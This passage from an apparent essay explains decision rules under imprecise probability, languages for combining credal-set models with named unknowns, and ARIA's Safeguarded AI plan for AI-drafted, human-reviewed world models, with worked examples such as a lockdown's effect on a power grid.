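The philosopher Jon Williamson has objected that imprecise beliefs paralyse decisions. Two bets on a coin of unknown bias may both have expected values anywhere from 0 to 1, so neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that representing such incomparability is one of the reasons to have imprecise beliefs. Maximin avoids Williamson's problem because it always gives a ranking, but an agent that uses it may never leave the status quo.

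*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives a clear example of this. A planner knows everyone's welfare under the current policy but knows only from a vote who would be better off under a new one. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 1, everyone is now at 0.5, and 90% prefer the new policy. Each supporter might gain anywhere from almost nothing to 0.5, and each opponent might lose anywhere from almost nothing to 0.5, so average welfare under the new policy could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. Maximin keeps the current policy, as it would after any vote short of unanimity.

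Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. That regret is 0.45 for keeping the current policy and 0.05 for changing it, so the planner makes the change. In general, the planner adopts the new policy if the share of voters who favour it is larger than average welfare under the current one.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that the two rules differ only when there are several priors. Regret is measured against what a fully informed agent would expect to get. This baseline varies between priors, so using it can change the worst case, as the change of scoring did for the maximin doctor.

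Under minimax regret, an agent randomises between two options when either might be better. If option *a* could be better by at most *A*, and option *b* by at most *B*, the agent takes *a* with probability *A*/(*A* + *B*). This limits its expected regret to *AB*/(*A* + *B*). *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives this formula for choices of this kind. In the bandit with ranges, the first arm could be better by 0.3 and the second by 0.5, so the agent pulls the first arm 37.5% of the time. Compared with always pulling the second arm, this lowers its largest expected regret from 0.3 to about 0.19 a round, and its guaranteed reward from 0.4 to about 0.36. In the trap bandit, the rule is almost as cautious as maximin. As far as the agent knows, the better arm could be better by 0.4 or worse by 9.6, so the agent pulls it on only 4% of rounds.

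A drawback of minimax regret is that the value of an option depends on what else is available. Suppose X pays 5 in one state of the world and 1 in another, while Y pays 2 and 3. X has the smaller maximum regret, 2 against 3. If a third option, Z, pays −5 and 8, the maximum regrets become 7 for X, 5 for Y and 10 for Z, so the agent switches from X to Y because of an option it doesn't take. A system that generates candidate policies automatically could change its choice in this way whenever another bad candidate was added. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) also gives an example in which minimax regret ranks last the option that maximin ranks first. Kosoy notes that the theory can accommodate minimax regret as a form of maximin if its hypotheses may depend on the agent's reward function.

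### Hurwicz weighting and E-admissibility

Hurwicz weighting is the most direct way to make maximin less cautious. It values an option at

*h* × (lower expectation) + (1 − *h*) × (upper expectation),

where *h* is an index of pessimism between 0 and 1. E-admissibility instead keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* compares rules of this kind on six gambles on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%.

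| Gamble | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.10 | −0.30 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Under maximin, the agent takes gamble 5. Gamble 5 is not the best choice for any chance of heads, so it is not E-admissible. Gamble 2 is best below 40%, gamble 3 between 40% and 67%, and gamble 1 above 67%. By taking gamble 5 instead of gamble 3, the agent improves its worst case by 0.07 but gives up as much as 0.35. Under Hurwicz weighting, the agent takes gamble 5 only if *h* is above 5/6, and gamble 3 if *h* is between 1/7 and 5/6.

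An agent that can randomise can avoid this apparent overcaution. If it takes gamble 3 with probability 80% and gamble 2 with probability 20%, its expected payoff is 2.40 whichever way the coin lands. A maximin agent prefers this mixture to gamble 5's 2.35, provided that whatever sets the coin's bias cannot foresee the agent's random choice.

Both rules have drawbacks for an agent. E-admissibility often permits several options. It allows either arm in both of the bandits above, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them. Hurwicz weighting always ranks the options, but someone has to justify the index. In the trap bandit, the agent takes the better arm only if *h* is below 0.04, and a developer who could defend that number could probably have defended a 4% limit on the risk. The value Hurwicz weighting assigns is also no longer a guarantee, and in general it isn't concave, so it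 falls outside the class of beliefs that infra-Bayesian theory covers.

The worst case is hard to avoid in a safety requirement, because a bound that must hold in every allowed world must hold in the worst one. A less cautious rule could still choose among the policies that meet the bound, but how much this helps depends on the model. Suppose developers require the chance of a catastrophe in the trap bandit to stay below 5% over 100 rounds. If the model sets no limit on the chance of a risky world, the agent can take the better arm only five times. If the model limits that chance to 2%, the agent can take the better arm on every round and still keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1.3%.

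## Choosing a language in which models can be combined

The trap bandit has two arms and one unknown danger, so its whole model fits in a paragraph. But a model for a real safety requirement has to cover several subjects. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives two examples of how subjects interact. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. Epidemiologists, grid engineers and research managers each have their own kinds of model, and someone has to join them before anyone can prove that a policy is safe across all these subjects.

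### A general language instead of a list of things

An ontology is the set of kinds of things, quantities and relations that a model contains. If a designer fixed the ontology in advance, with entries for people, hospitals and power lines, it would be inadequate as soon as a modeller needed something else, such as a household battery that buys and sells electricity.

Dalrymple's argument against a fixed list draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton observed that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, and that general methods with more computing power keep outperforming those systems. He concluded that because the outside world is endlessly complex, researchers should build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Dalrymple's equivalent is a meta-ontology,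 a general language in which people can write and combine many ontologies. Ordinary differential equations are one example, since the same notation can describe planets, infections and electric currents without a built-in term for any of them.

Sutton's essay supports the part of this proposal that avoids fixing the list of things by hand, but it equally supports skipping readable models and training a large neural network to predict. Dalrymple argues for a readable language on separate grounds. A safety proof assumes the model is true of the environment, so people have to be able to read the model in order to check it.

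Differential equations alone are not general enough, since they are poorly suited to describing a circuit breaker that trips or a committee that approves a drug. An appendix to the thesis lists the languages that the new language should unify.

| Family | Members on the list | Possible use in a model of an epidemic and a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | ordinary, partial, stochastic, with random jumps | voltages, or the temperature along a cable |
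| Markov processes | in discrete or continuous time, with decisions or several players | patients who fall ill and recover |
| Hybrid systems | smooth change interrupted by sudden switches | a generator that shuts down when it overheats |
| Petri nets | tokens that move between places | vaccine doses moving from factory to clinic |
| Probabilistic models | Bayesian networks, causal models, probabilistic programs, language models | how age and exposure affect the risk of infection |

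The language should not assume that a system has finitely many states, or even finitely many dimensions. Dalrymple asks only that the state space be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. The real line qualifies, because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover it. So does the set of all temperature profiles of bounded steepness along a cable, although describing one profile exactly takes infinitely many numbers.

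The thesis defines dynamics just as broadly, as any rule for deducing information about some observable quantities from information about others. A simulation fits this definition because it calculates the next state from the present one. Ohm's law also fits, since it gives the current from the voltage or the voltage from the current, with neither fixed as the input.

The language also has to connect descriptions at different scales. Dalrymple posted a proposal in 2022 as davidad, and a commenter on it pictured a model with levels from quantum chemistry up to strawberries on a plate. A coarse level leaves out detail, so it often cannot give a single probability for what happens next. For example, the number of infected people in a city next week depends on who meets whom, but a model that tracks only the number infected leaves that out. It can give at most a range of probabilities. Dalrymple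 therefore wants the language to handle ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty together, "within one monad".

### How an unknown choice turns into a coin toss

Combining the two kinds of uncertainty is harder than it sounds. Write A + B for a fair coin toss between A and B, and A ? B for a choice between them about which nothing is known. Three laws look obvious:

- Identical options leave nothing to choose, so A + A = A and A ? A = A.
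- The order of the options does not matter, so A + B = B + A and A ? B = B ? A.
- The coin and the unknown choice can swap places, so (A ? B) + (C ? D) = (A + C) ? (B + D).

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, set out a known argument that these laws cannot all hold:

A ? B = (A ? B) + (A ? B), because the two options are identical

= (A ? B) + (B ? A), because order does not matter

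= (A + B) ? (B + A), because the coin and the unknown choice can swap places

= (A + B) ? (A + B), because order does not matter

= A + B, because the two options are identical.

Complete ignorance has become a fair coin, which is the very assumption that Knightian uncertainty was meant to avoid.

Any repair has to give up at least one law. Some mathematicians give up the law that A ? A equals A, by using collections in which the same result can appear more than once. The usual repair is to give up the swap and use convex sets of distributions, or credal sets. A ? B then stands for every weighted average of A and B. (A ? B) + (B ? A) allows A to happen for certain, because the unknown choices after heads and after tails may both come out as A, while (A + B) ? (B + A) allows only an even chance of each. *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, 2020)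 cites about ten earlier works that use convex sets for this purpose. Its equations replace the swap with a weaker law, in which a coin toss between A and an unknown choice, A + (B ? C), equals (A + B) ? (A + C).

### Chaining two uncertain steps

In this setting, a monad is a rule for chaining uncertain steps. It specifies how to treat a definite result as an uncertain step with only one possible outcome, and how to feed every possible result of one step into the next to get a single uncertain result. That result must not depend on how one groups the steps. For ordinary probabilities, the rule is to multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the products for paths that lead to the same result.

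The rule for credal sets applies this to every possible choice of distributions. A choice consists of one distribution from the first step's set and, for each result that distribution allows, one from the second step's set. Chaining these as ordinary probabilities gives a combined distribution, and the distributions from all the choices form the combined set.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, also by Liell-Cock and Staton, has an example with a robot that crosses a road in two moves, first to the middle and then to the far side. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and if a move fails, the robot stays where it is. The chance that it reaches the far side is therefore between

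0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The chance that it ends in the middle of the road is less straightforward. The robot gets there by succeeding and then failing, or by failing and then succeeding. The rule for credal sets allows the second move's probability to depend on how the first went, so the highest chance comes from a probability of 0.6 on the first move, 0.6 on the second after a success and 0.9 after a failure:

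0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60.

If the second move's unknown probability doesn't depend on what happened before, the highest chance is only 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The table also gives the worst expected score if the far side is worth 10 points, the middle −10 and the near side 0.

| Quantity | Second probability may depend on the first result | Second probability is the same either way |
|---|---|---|
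| Chance of the far side | 0.36 to 0.81 | 0.36 to 0.81 |
| Chance of the middle | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Worst expected score | −2.4 | −1.2 |

Which column is right depends on what is unknown. If there might be mud at one spot on the road, the second move's probability depends on where the robot is, and the wider ranges apply. If the unknown is the wind at the time of the second move, the narrower ranges apply. The rule for credal sets gives the wider ranges in both cases.

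It also makes the order of steps matter. Suppose someone bets that a fair coin will match a hidden switch. If the model sets the switch and then tosses the coin, the chance of a match is exactly one half. If the model tosses the coin first, the rule lets the switch depend on the coin, and the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call such a monad non-commutative. Liell-Cock and Staton note that this appears to contradict a lemma in the earlier literature.

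The effect would be a nuisance in a large model. Two teams might describe parts of the world that don't influence each other, and the safety bound would still depend on whose part came first. Participants at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, raised this as an open question and suggested giving the unknowns variable names.

### Naming the unknowns

*Compositional imprecise probability* carries out this suggestion. Unknown choices with the same name always have the same outcome, and those with different names vary independently. A program with *k* named yes-or-no unknowns stands for 2*ᵏ* ordinary distributions, one for each combination of answers. The collapse into a coin toss no longer follows, because A ? B and B ? A with the same name always select different options. Swapping the options is allowed only if "yes" and "no" are swapped too.

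Suppose a fair coin decides which of two rules applies. After heads, an unknown choice gives red or green, and after tails, an unknown choice gives red or blue. Green pays $10, blue costs $10 and red pays nothing. If both rules use the same unknown choice, the result is certain red, an even chance of green and blue, or some mixture of these, and the expected payoff is always 0. If each rule uses a separate unknown choice, the expected payoff can be anywhere from −$5 to $5. A language that cannot name its unknown choices must either treat these two cases as the same program or give up one of the ordinary laws for rearranging programs.

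Liell-Cock and Staton prove that chaining steps with names never gives a wider credal set than the unnamed rule, and it can give a narrower one, as in the robot example. They also prove that adding further equations to simplify the theory would equate programs that have different credal sets or break the laws for combining programs. The names are therefore needed to combine models freely.

One common kind of unknown, a physical constant that stays the same at every step, still needs care because each named unknown in the theory is a single fresh draw. Suppose the robot's two moves share one success probability *p*, between 0.6 and 0.9, and the loss is 3 for ending in the middle and 2 for ending on the far side. The expected loss is 6*p* − 4*p*², which is highest at *p* = 0.75.

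| How the modeller represents *p* | Worst expected cost |
|---|---|
| Exactly, as one constant with any value in the range | 2.25 |
| As one unknown choice between 0.6 and 0.9, used for both moves | 2.16 |
| As two separate unknowns, one for each move | 2.34 |

The single unknown choice understates the danger, even though it looks like the natural way to write a shared constant, because the worst value lies between the two extremes. Separate unknowns are safer in a model meant for safety proofs because they overstate the danger.

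### What works so far

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* implements its language as a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines. The library turns a program into a decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions. An ordinary coin toss becomes a question with fixed probabilities, and an unknown choice becomes a question whose probabilities are left unspecified until the final calculation. Existing software for ordinary probabilistic programs can therefore do most of the computation.

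The library has three ways to find the worst case. The first tries every combination of answers, which gives exact bounds, but the work doubles with each new unknown. A model with one unknown for every hour of a week would have 2¹⁶⁸ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁵⁰. The second adjusts the unknowns step by step in whatever direction lowers the score. This is much faster but can miss the worst case. In a test on versions of Ellsberg's urn with up to 15 colours, it was accurate only up to nine. The third replaces each open probability with the interval from 0 to 1 and calculates with intervals. The result always encloses the true bounds, but the method treats each use of a shared unknown as independent, so in the example with colours it gives −$5 to $5 where the exact answer is 0.

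A proof could rely on the exact method or the interval method. The step-by-step search is more useful for finding counterexamples, since any bad case it finds is real.

Choosing between languages involves some of the same trade-off. Liell-Cock and Staton compare their library with noDice, a 2026 language that adds unnamed unknown choices to an existing system. They say noDice has state-of-the-art algorithms, but that independent steps can't always be reordered because the choices are unnamed.

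*Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) gives a way to draw such models. Boxes stand for processes, wires between boxes carry information, and an extra set of wires carries the unknowns. A process with four unknown bits is a list of 16 ordinary probability tables, one for each setting of those bits. The paper extends an existing set of equations for ordinary probability with a symbol for an unknown bit and an equation under which producing the bit and then discarding it has no effect. The enlarged set is enough to prove every true equality between diagrams of this kind, so a program could check that two teams' diagrams describe the same process. The extra wires can also represent interventions on a causal model, such as forcing a variable to a chosen value, which would help with requirements that compare a policy with doing nothing.

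These results cover only finite systems, which leaves out most of the languages that Dalrymple wants to unify. Liell-Cock and Staton include continuous quantities and programs that repeat indefinitely among the problems still to solve, and a model of a power grid would need both. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 theory projects, on subjects including Petri nets, dynamical systems and supermartingale certificates. Kosoy leads one of them, on learning theory. The projects are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications, controllers and certificates.

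*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, keeps the aim of a meta-ontology that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It compares this ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis for the database language SQL. The comparison is discouraging in one respect, because Codd's model could ignore time, chance and continuous change. Ammann writes that the programme still has to determine the meta-ontology.

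### The attempt at an infra-Bayesian logic

Researchers in Kosoy's own programme tried a different kind of language, an infra-Bayesian logic. A person would state a partial hypothesis as a logical sentence and use "and", "or" and "for all" to build larger hypotheses from smaller ones. The researchers did not find a satisfactory semantics, which is a rule for determining which belief each sentence expresses.

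Under such a rule, even combining two models with "and" can go wrong, because a tiny revision to one model can turn a precise forecast into a contradiction. Suppose one team's model puts the chance of a flood between 20% and 40%, and another's puts it between 40% and 70%. If "and" keeps only the distributions that both models allow, the chance must be exactly 40%. If the first team then lowers its upper limit to 39.9%, no distribution satisfies both models, and a maximin agent treats the resulting empty set as an impossible event.

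The languages with named unknowns avoid this problem because they combine models by feeding one model's results into another. But people who merge two models of the same river will still need some form of "and", and they will have to decide what happens when the models disagree.

### Whether credal sets are enough

Very little of this work uses anything specific to infra-Bayesianism. In the 2022 proposal, davidad explained that "infra-Bayesian" mostly meant credal sets, which several people had rediscovered under different names, each adding their own peculiarities. Liell-Cock and Staton thank Kosoy and Appel for discussions, but their working language is based on the older theory of imprecise probability. The 2026 thesis does not mention infra-Bayesianism.

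Ordinary credal sets lack one feature that Dalrymple asks for in the 2024 thesis, which is allowing for processes that never finish, and so for probabilities that add up to less than 1. Dalrymple cites a construction by Mio and colleagues and another from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, and notes that the two groups independently arrived at much the same structure. However, the missing probability represents a process that has stopped in the work of Mio and colleagues, whereas it represents a contradiction in Gelb's model of predictors.

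One of this structure's equations makes an unknown choice between an outcome and stopping equal to the outcome alone. This does no harm in a proof that an explosion has at most a 1% chance, if a stopped process cannot explode. But a controller that might either keep the power on or crash would count as equal to one that keeps the power on. To prove that the power stays on, a modeller must therefore describe the crash as an explicit state of the world.

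Credal sets alone may not be enough for updating. The Haskell library handles an observation by conditioning each distribution separately, the rule that makes a player abandon a good plan in Ellsberg's urn. This rule also causes dilation in the bet on the coin and the switch. If the switch cannot depend on the coin, a $1 bet on a match is worth 50 cents, but its worst-case value drops to zero once the player sees the coin. The unnamed rule for credal sets avoids this conflict only if the coin toss comes first in the model, because the bet is then worth nothing from the start. With named unknowns, the bet is worth 50 cents in either order, so an agent that uses this tighter model can no longer update by conditioning each distribution separately.

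Developers can avoid the difficulty by proving a complete policy safe against the original model before the system observes anything. The infra-Bayesian update becomes useful if the system also revises its beliefs and makes new plans while it runs. The 2022 proposal included a component of this sort, an "infra-Bayesian form of sensor fusion" that would combine readings from many instruments into an estimate of the state of the world.

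The language must also be able to express predictors, because a market or a bank may respond to the controller's whole policy. It cannot do this if the environment receives only the controller's actions. Dalrymple requires the language to express neural networks, so that specifications can refer to the controller. In principle, a modeller could use the same feature to describe a bank that runs a copy of the controller before deciding on the loan.

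## Growing the model with AI modellers and human reviewers

Under the Open Agency Architecture, a plan that davidad posted in 2022, AI systems write most of the models and people approve the results. Separate systems handle learning about the world, planning and acting, so people can inspect the model before any planner uses it.

The model grows through a cycle of five steps, which Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023):

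1. An agenda-setting system helps people decide what to model next.
2. AI modellers draft formal pieces of the model from scientific papers and data.
3. Human experts review each piece.
4. Version-control software, like the software programmers use to manage shared code, records every edit, who approved it and where the experts disagree.
5. AI "elicitors" help people state their requirements in the model's terms, and people revise those statements when the terms change.

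### A lockdown reaches the power grid

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives the example of a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity, but does not work through it. Suppose a region already has an epidemic model and a grid model. The epidemic model tracks infections and includes a lockdown that starts when hospitals fill up. The grid model gives the normal demand for each hour, which is 40 gigawatts (GW) on a mild spring afternoon. Wind farms and power stations that operators cannot turn down quickly supply 32 GW of this. If demand fell below 32 GW, the grid would have more power than it could use, which can force generators to shut down.

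The agenda-setters choose the link between the two models as the next task. An AI modeller reads studies of past lockdowns and proposes a patch, which is a change small enough for one expert in the subject to understand completely. This patch replaces the grid model's demand with

(1 − *u* × *lockdown*) × normal demand, where *u* is between 0.10 and 0.15.

The epidemic model sets *lockdown* to 1 during a lockdown and 0 otherwise. The fall in demand, *u*, has a range but no probabilities. Afternoon demand in a lockdown is therefore between 34 and 36 GW, and the grid has at least 2 GW to spare.

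A patch this short can run perfectly and still be wrong, so the reviewer has several things to check:

- What *u* is a share of. If the studies measured only offices and shops, and these use half of the electricity, their share of the fall is only 5% to 7.5% of total demand.
- Whether the figures for normal demand include a past lockdown. If they do, the model counts part of the fall twice.
- Whether *u* stays the same throughout a lockdown or can change from hour to hour.
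- Whether *u* depends on something that is also unknown in the epidemic model.

The last check needs someone who understands both subjects. Suppose a share *c* of people, between 50% and 75%, comply with a lockdown. Electricity demand falls by 0.2*c*, and the lockdown lasts 6/*c* weeks because infections fall faster when more people stay at home. The total loss of demand is then 0.2*c* × 6/*c* = 1.2 weeks' worth, whatever *c* is. If the two models treat the fall in demand and the length of the lockdown as separate unknowns, the calculated loss ranges from 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 weeks' worth to 0.15 × 12 = 1.8. The wider range is safe to use in a proof, but an electricity company that had to prove it could survive a lockdown would have to plan for a loss 50% larger than any that could happen.

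Reviewers can also find mistakes without reading the patch. The 2022 plan includes modellers that search for events that the formal model allows but people would find very surprising. Here, a modeller might produce a lockdown that starts and stops every hour, moving demand by at least 4 GW each time. An epidemiologist would see at once that the model needs a minimum length for lockdowns, but might never have noticed the omission in the code.

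### When the experts disagree

Suppose a second expert, with data from heavy industry, estimates the fall in demand at between 12% and 22%. The model could represent this disagreement in several ways.

| What the model allows | Fall in demand | Lowest demand | Largest surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first expert's range | 10% to 15% | 34 GW | none |
| The second expert's range | 12% to 22% | 31.2 GW | 0.8 GW |
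| Only what both experts allow | 12% to 15% | 34 GW | none |
| The average of the two ranges | 11% to 18.5% | 32.6 GW | none |
| Whatever either expert allows | 10% to 22% | 31.2 GW | 0.8 GW |

If nobody can say which expert is right, a safety proof needs the Knightian union in the last row. Averaging hides the danger that the second expert has pointed out. davidad wants the version-control record to show where people defer to each other and where they agree to disagree. If the first expert defers to the second on heavy industry, the model can drop the first range. Otherwise it keeps both. Kolly and Segerie expect that, with many such disagreements, the result will look more like a collection of world models than a single one.

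The union would need more care if the ranges did not overlap. If one expert said 5% to 10% and the other 18% to 22%, the union would allow a coin toss between a fall of 7% and a fall of 20%, but it would rule out a fall of 14%. The reviewers would have to decide whether they meant to exclude falls between 10% and 18%.

Accepting the second expert's range widens the model, so any proof that relied on the spare 2 GW no longer holds. The planner must find a new policy, perhaps one that turns down some power stations before a lockdown begins. A patch that narrows the model leaves every existing proof valid, because a policy that is safe in every world of a set is also safe in every world of a subset. Reviewers therefore need to check narrowing patches most carefully, since these can exclude the true world without the proof checker reporting an error.

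### Restating what people want

Requirements depend on the model's concepts. Suppose people first require that the supply of power never falls short of demand. A later patch lets the grid operator disconnect customers in an emergency, which splits "demand" into the power customers want and the power they are allowed to draw. If the software used the second meaning of "demand" in the old requirement, the operator could meet it by disconnecting a hospital.

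The 2022 plan therefore has a second version-control system for preferences. When the model changes, people "rebase" their requirements, Git's term for reapplying edits on top of a newer version. Software can find every requirement that mentions demand, but people have to choose the new wording. Some elicitors would help by looking for events that meet every current requirement but that people would hate, such as a grid that stays balanced because the operator has disconnected a whole town.

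### How well language models write world models

In 2023, Kolly and Segerie thought that the AI modellers would have to be close to human-level general intelligence. Language models have since become much better at this kind of work. *Text2World* (2025) tested them on turning descriptions into symbolic world models. Error messages helped the language models fix their syntax, but the researchers also examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistakes by hand and found world models that ran but lacked necessary components. A reviewer of the lockdown patch would most need to catch this kind of mistake.

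By 2026, having a language model write its world model as a program had become a research area of its own. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the approach is appealing because people can inspect, replay and verify the program separately from the language model that wrote it.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) tested the approach on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is. The system writes a Python program that predicts the next state of the game, and checks the program against every move so far. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the system stops its current plan, gathers a few related examples and rewrites the program. It also keeps notes in ordinary language and a table of how each type of object has responded to each action.

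The benchmark's score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it uses compared with a human player. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on its own and 78.4% with OPINE-World, which finished 20 of the 25 public games. Without the table of responses, the system scored 58.2% and finished 12 games. In its worst failures, the system never discovered a rule it needed because it kept repeating familiar actions.

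The table is also the basis of a measure that Courtis and colleagues called ontology error. The system groups its observations by type of object, action and surroundings. If a group has *n* observations, and *C*(*e*) of them show effect *e*, the system estimates the probability of that effect as

(*C*(*e*) + 1) / (*n* + *m*),

where *m* is the number of different effects seen anywhere. The group's uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities divided by log *m*, so it is 1 if all effects are equally likely and close to 0 if one effect almost always happens. Ontology error is the average of these uncertainties, weighted by the number of observations in each group.

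Suppose a player presses "right" 100 times, moving on 60 presses and staying still on 40. If these are the only two effects, the uncertainty is 0.97. The system then proposes a new concept, whether a wall is in the way. The path was clear for all 60 moves, and a wall was in the way for all 40 failures. Splitting the presses into these two groups lowers the average uncertainty to 0.14. With only ten presses (six moves and four failures), the same split would lower it from 0.98 to 0.59, because small groups leave more uncertainty even when every outcome in them is the same.

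This could help set the agenda for a larger model. The system looks first at groups with many observations but mixed effects, because the model often lacks a concept there. The games are deterministic, so mixed effects there always mean that something is missing or misread. But if demand fell by 12% in some lockdowns and 20% in others, the model might lack a concept such as the share of heavy industry, or the fall might vary by chance. Entropy alone cannot distinguish between the two. Courtis and colleagues now prefer to call the measure "aggregate uncertainty", because hidden state and mistakes in recognising objects also raise it. They add that the system would need significant extensions to handle random or continuous worlds, and both the epidemic and the grid are such worlds.

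Their experiments on program structure also bear on whether patches can stay small. When the researchers changed how one existing object behaved, a program organised flexibly around objects needed fewer edits than one with a single large rule. When a new level introduced new objects and relations, the repairs affected several types of object and most of this advantage disappeared. A lockdown that changes electricity demand is more like the second case because it connects two previously separate subjects.

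The notes in ordinary language also reduced the work of early learning. They recorded the evidence for each idea, the explanations the system had abandoned and the questions still open. This supports keeping the reasons for each patch next to the code, which a human reviewer would want anyway.

### Whether a program is worth writing

An agent can sometimes do without a formal model. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of an agent on the same 25 games. The first kept a description of the game in words but could write short scripts. The second also had to maintain a working simulation, the third had to simplify that simulation regularly, and the fourth also had to check it against every recorded observation.

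With GPT-5.5, the agent that used words scored higher than the one that only had to maintain a simulation. The agent that checked its simulation came first in all four main comparisons, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the agent that used words completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

For a capable agent, then, the main reason to write the model as a formal program is that other people can check it and prove things with it. In the experiment, simulations helped most reliably when the agent had to check them, which suggests that testing a model matters more than just making it formal. Rodionov notes that a program that reproduces the past may still be wrong about situations that nobody has observed. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), Rodionov's earlier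 paper, points out that many different models can fit a short record.

One response is to keep several candidate models. *Memento 3* (2026) describes a system that does this, giving each model written rules and a program and checking all the models against the same evidence. Programs that fit the evidence but make different predictions would be natural members of a Knightian union. Someone would still have to check whether the truth might lie outside the group, because a language model could make the same mistake in every draft.

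Results also depend on how much people already know about the subject. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) uses a language model to turn declared rules into simulators that predict exactly at any depth, whereas a learned model's errors build up with each step. The method works if someone can state the rules. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) evaluates programs that simulate physical scenes, and its October results show large gaps between code that runs and worlds that make physical sense. Nobody can state exact rules for how people respond to a lockdown, so drafting that part of the model would be harder than either task.

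### Who would review it

Many readers doubted that people could check such a model. Kolly and Segerie report Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the original infra-Bayesian posts. They also expected the modelling language to use category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and still wanted people to verify the model line by line.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an epidemiologist can judge the lockdown patch's range and named unknown without knowing what an infradistribution is. Kolly and Segerie point to AlgebraicJulia, software that aims to make category theory usable by non-mathematicians. Specialists would still have to check that the language combines patches correctly, but only once, not for every patch.

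davidad's own reply was that Google has several billion lines of code and that at least three people have reviewed every one. The comparison shows that review is possible on a huge scale, but Google's engineers also learn from failures, because people run the code every day. A model of a rare disaster gets no such feedback until the disaster happens. Dalrymple also warned that AI explanations are no substitute for understanding the formal model, since language models often say things that are untrue. If people have to read the model itself, AI systems can speed up the drafting much more than the reviewing.

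Building the model this way would take a great deal of work. Kolly and Segerie imagine AI systems going through two million scientific papers, only a handful of which would contain crucial information. If one paper in a hundred led to a patch, and three reviewers each spent a day on every patch, the reviews would take about 270 person-years. If every paper led to a patch, they would take about 27,000. These figures leave out the links between subjects. With 100 separate models, someone might need to consider 4,950 pairs.

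Dalrymple thought the whole project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. In a later comment on the exposition, a reviewer called this very implausible and doubted that anyone could use the approach to build a robot factory and prove it safe. The reviewer suggested building small prototypes early to test the ideas most likely to fail. Dalrymple had already agreed with another commenter that the work should start with much simpler worlds than ours.

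The 2023 roadmap included a prototype, a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" that researchers would build in the third quarter of that year and then adapt to electricity grids. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year did not know what the phrase meant and reported that Kosoy could not guess either. Nobody in the discussion explained the original idea, though another commenter suggested that it meant running the safety procedure inside a video game, and a later funding call asked for prototypes in environments such as Atari games.

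In a sensible version, the designers could leave an enemy's speed open within a range and require a policy that finishes the level at every speed. Such a version is easy enough to imagine that the absence of a public example is harder to excuse. One of the exposition's two writers later said the lack of prototypes was their main reason for not recommending such plans more strongly to policymakers.

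### What happened at ARIA

ARIA began a large test of the plan when it made Dalrymple a programme director. The Safeguarded AI programme started in 2024 with £59 million and had three parts: a modelling language and its software, machine learning, and applications. The machine-learning part was to use advanced AI to help experts write models and to train controllers that could be verified against those models.

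In Dalrymple's diagram, separate AI systems derive patches from conversations with scientists, from papers and from data, and people audit every patch. Dalrymple limits these systems to roughly human level and allows much stronger ones only for finding proofs and policies, where a small trusted program can check the results. This division is sensible because no such program can check whether a lockdown lowers demand by 10% to 15%.

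At first the programme followed this plan. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications. A later project on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models, which gives some idea of the human effort that goes into modelling a single industry.

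In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the main phase of the machine-learning work, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would probably have chosen no one. General AI models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now expected them to learn most of the necessary skills without special training. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the modelling and proof software instead.

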